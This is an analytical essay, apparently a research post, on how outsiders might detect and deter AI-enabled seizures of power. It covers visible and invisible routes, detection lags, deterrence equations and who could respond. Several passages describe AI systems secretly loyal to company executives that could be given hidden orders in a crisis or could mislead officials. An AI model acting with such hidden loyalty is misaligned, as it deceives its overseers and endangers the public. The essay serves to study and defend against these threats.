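Historically, some types of power grab have been much faster than others. In the AXRP interview, Davidson contrasts military coups, in which power changes hands abruptly, with executive coups, in which a head of state removes one check after another. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which declined from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state through many public struggles. The future ruler was in jail at one point. Outsiders have time to respond to an executive coup, although they may disagree about when it has gone too far.

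A military coup leaves much less time for exposure, and plotters don't need the support of most of the army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that plotters succeed by making soldiers expect them to succeed. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they think the others will join. Plotters might seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. They might also call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone has already agreed, and see whether anyone objects.

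Davidson thinks it could be enough for a company's executives to seize power if 10 percent of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to them and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The executives could spend years getting their systems into the army and then need only hours to use them.

Exposure before the announcement can therefore make officers doubt it, as well as bring in the police. If officers have all heard credible evidence of a plot, and know that their colleagues have heard it too, each has less reason to believe an announcement that everyone supports the new rulers. A confidential warning to one ministry would not have this effect. The same evidence would have much less effect once the announcement has been broadcast and nobody has resisted.

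### Visible and invisible routes

Building up a military force is slow and conspicuous today, but some routes to power are faster or less conspicuous. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Route | What outsiders could see | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly building weapons | Factories, deliveries, permits | Months to years |
| Training a model in a new data center | Construction, power supply, chip purchases | A year or more at the largest scale |
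| Using AI for political strategy | Donations, lobbying, changes in the law | Months to years |
| Selling a secretly loyal system to an army | The contract, but not the loyalty | Years to spread, hours to use |
| Hacking automated weapons | Very little before the attack | Days to months |
| Turning civilian robots into a force | Everything except the new purpose | Years to build, days to redirect |

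Faster analysis by AI tends to help outsiders most with slow routes to power, where they need it least. Routes that need factories, robots or new data centers produce many of the records that AI can read quickly, but they also take so long that human analysts might detect the attempt in time. Routes that use existing compute, software and institutions can be much faster, and they leave little for AI to analyze.

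In the invented race, outsiders have a lag of 180 days, which AI cuts to 126 days by making the analysis ten times faster. If a secret arms factory takes 600 days, outsiders find it 420 days early without AI and 474 days early with it. If a hacking plot takes 60 days and leaves its first trace at the start, they are 120 days late without AI and 66 days late with it. The faster analysis changes whether outsiders find the plot in time only if conversion takes between 126 and 180 days. If AI speeds up corroboration as well, the range widens to between 96 and 180 days.

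The hacking example makes detection by outsiders look easier than it might be, because the plot might leave no trace before the attack. People with access to a company can also miss diverted compute. Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's work at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between improving its models' capabilities and making them safer. The summary gives no reason, and companies have ordinary reasons to protect such figures. Without the check, METR could not verify the division, even though it held about fifteen interviews with staff and saw a great deal of internal data.

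Plots that combine visible and invisible stages weaken the claim that faster analysis is of little use. Consider a group that spends 40 days on secret planning with diverted chips and then 160 days buying and preparing equipment. The whole plot takes 200 days, and the first trace appears on day 40:

40 + 180 = day 220, which is 20 days too late

40 + 126 = day 166, which is 34 days early

In this case, the outcome depends on how quickly outsiders analyze the evidence, even though they could not see the plan begin. Software that linked purchases by several unfamiliar companies could be very useful.

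In Forethought's robot scenario, however, the visible stage comes first, when there may not yet be a plot to find. That time might still be useful, because a government that knew how many robots a company was building could insist, years before any crisis and without proving bad intent, that no single executive be able to redirect them all.

A secretly loyal military system similarly gives outsiders time to act, because they can see the sale years before anyone gives the system a hidden order. They could press the army to buy from several developers, test the systems independently, and keep a way to switch the systems off. Faster analysis would help by showing how dependent the army was becoming on one supplier, even if it never revealed the loyalty.

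### Whether imperfect monitoring can deter

Monitoring can also work by discouraging people from starting a plot. Cryptographers use the term covert adversary for someone who will cheat only if the cheating is likely to go unnoticed. Such a person is easier to stop than an open attacker, who can keep trying after each failure, because being caught once may be enough to ruin a secret plan. Deterrence works when:

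probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Suppose an executive could gain $10 million by secretly using the company's chips for a private business, but would lose $500 million in shares and fines if caught. If the chance of being caught were just over 2 percent, the scheme would lose money on average. Outsiders could therefore deter the executive even if they missed most cheating, as long as the executive believed the chance of being caught was at least that high.

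Fear of detection can also slow a plot down. A group might complete its computing work in 100 days with 174,000 H100e, the equivalent of 10 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If it used only 20,000 H100e to avoid attention, and compute was the only limit, the same work would take:

100 × 174,000 ÷ 20,000 = 870 days

An auditor with access to job records would find the smaller project harder to spot, but would have more than two years to look. Auditors can therefore be useful even if they will never catch every small project, as long as they make large ones too risky.

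Being slower is not always safer for the plotters. Suppose that a fast plot lasts 5 months and has a 20 percent chance of exposure each month, while a cautious one lasts 20 months and has a 5 percent chance each month. If the months are independent, the total chance of exposure is:

fast plot: 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 percent

cautious plot: 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

The cautious group has cut its monthly risk of exposure by three quarters, but its total risk is almost unchanged because its plot takes four times as long. If caution reduced the monthly risk to 1 percent instead, the total would fall to 18 percent. The argument for deterrence depends on whether careful plotters still leave some evidence.

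Forethought gives another reason for optimism, which is that many people who could seize power may be opportunists who would consider it only if they had an easy chance. Measures that a determined group could eventually remove might still stop most attempts, because an opportunist would have to take conspicuous steps to remove them. An executive who first had to end an audit program and replace the security team would have more time to reconsider and would give outsiders more to notice.

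However, deterrence works poorly when success would remove the penalty. An executive who cheats on taxes will still face the same courts next year. A group that takes control of the courts won't, so only exposure in time counts. For a power grab, the condition becomes:

probability of exposure in time × cost of failure > probability of success × gain from success

If the group values power nine times as highly as it fears punishment, and its attempt can end only in success or in exposure that stops it, the group will go ahead unless the chance of timely exposure is above 90 percent. The evidence on satellites, meters and company accounts gives no reason to think outsiders could come close to a 90 percent chance of detecting diverted compute in time. Harsher penalties would do little to deter the group, since a life sentence is already about as much as most plotters could lose.

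People who expect to lose their position anyway are also hard to deter. In the robot scenario, the chief executive acts when the government tries to break up the company. An investigation could likewise prompt a group to act if it made them believe their chance was about to disappear. Deterrence is weaker when people can easily explain away suspicious evidence, because being noticed then does them little harm. Monitors can't solve this by treating every anomaly as proof, since most of their alarms would be false.

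### Who could act, and how quickly

The invented race allows 30 days for an official response, which may be optimistic. Regulators took months over xAI's gas turbines, whereas xAI could remove an instruction from Grok the same day because it controlled the system. Once a plot is exposed, the people who could stop it fastest by technical means might be the plotters themselves or companies that do business with them.

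Cloud suppliers could cut off rented chips within hours. But a supplier would hesitate to disable a customer worth billions of dollars because of an analyst's report, and the customer could move its work to another cloud. Suppliers also couldn't cut off the many chips that Google and SpaceX own. Ending a contract may take too long as well. SpaceX would ordinarily have to give Anthropic 90 days' notice to end their contract, which is nearly all of a 100-day conversion.

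A company's board can dismiss its chief executive in a day, but the decision may not last. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and brought him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute was not about a coup, and if AI systems did most of a company's work, a staff revolt might put less pressure on the board. But for the dismissal to take effect, the systems would still have to follow the board's instructions rather than the former chief executive's.

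Judges can approve a search warrant or a temporary order within days when the evidence is strong, but they can't do much with a puzzling satellite image. Legislators can question executives in public, but a new law would usually take too long. Armies and ministries could switch off a suspect AI system faster than any court could rule on it, if they had another system or enough trained people to take over. This is one practical reason for Forethought's advice that armed forces buy from several independent AI developers.

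Some responses don't need to wait for full exposure. With analysis ten times faster, outsiders in the invented race have a first explanation of the evidence after:

30 + 15 + 6 = 51 days

At that point, a regulator could ask the company to preserve its records, or a customer could delay installing its newest model. If the suspicion turned out to be wrong, both could reverse these steps with little harm. Waiting for corroboration and official acceptance would take until day 126. But an early inquiry warns a guilty group, which could then destroy evidence or act sooner.

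Governments could save further time by deciding in advance what would trigger an inspection and who would carry it out. Otherwise officials may spend the 30 days arguing over whose job it is. They may also doubt that anything unusual is happening. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that, after so many exaggerated claims, people could dismiss even an AI researcher's report of extraordinary progress as hype. The essay suggests that evidence of real-world harm caused by an AI system might be somewhat more convincing. But outsiders who waited for such harm would lose much of the time that early detection was meant to give them.

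A group with allies in government might also be able to delay an investigation, and officials who used the company's AI might be getting advice from a system secretly loyal to the company's executives. Forethought warns that such a system could mislead the group's opponents on technical and strategic questions. Analysts would be safer sending their evidence to several bodies that don't depend on one another, such as state prosecutors, members of Congress from both parties, cloud suppliers and foreign governments. This would make a cover-up harder, but it would also make the plotters more likely to learn of the investigation.

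If exposure comes too late to stop the power grab, people might still refuse to cooperate with the new rulers. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power to a more democratic government after widespread dissatisfaction. The country could not function without the cooperation of other parts of society. Davidson expects powerful AI to weaken this check, because rulers could use it to replace people who refused to work for them.
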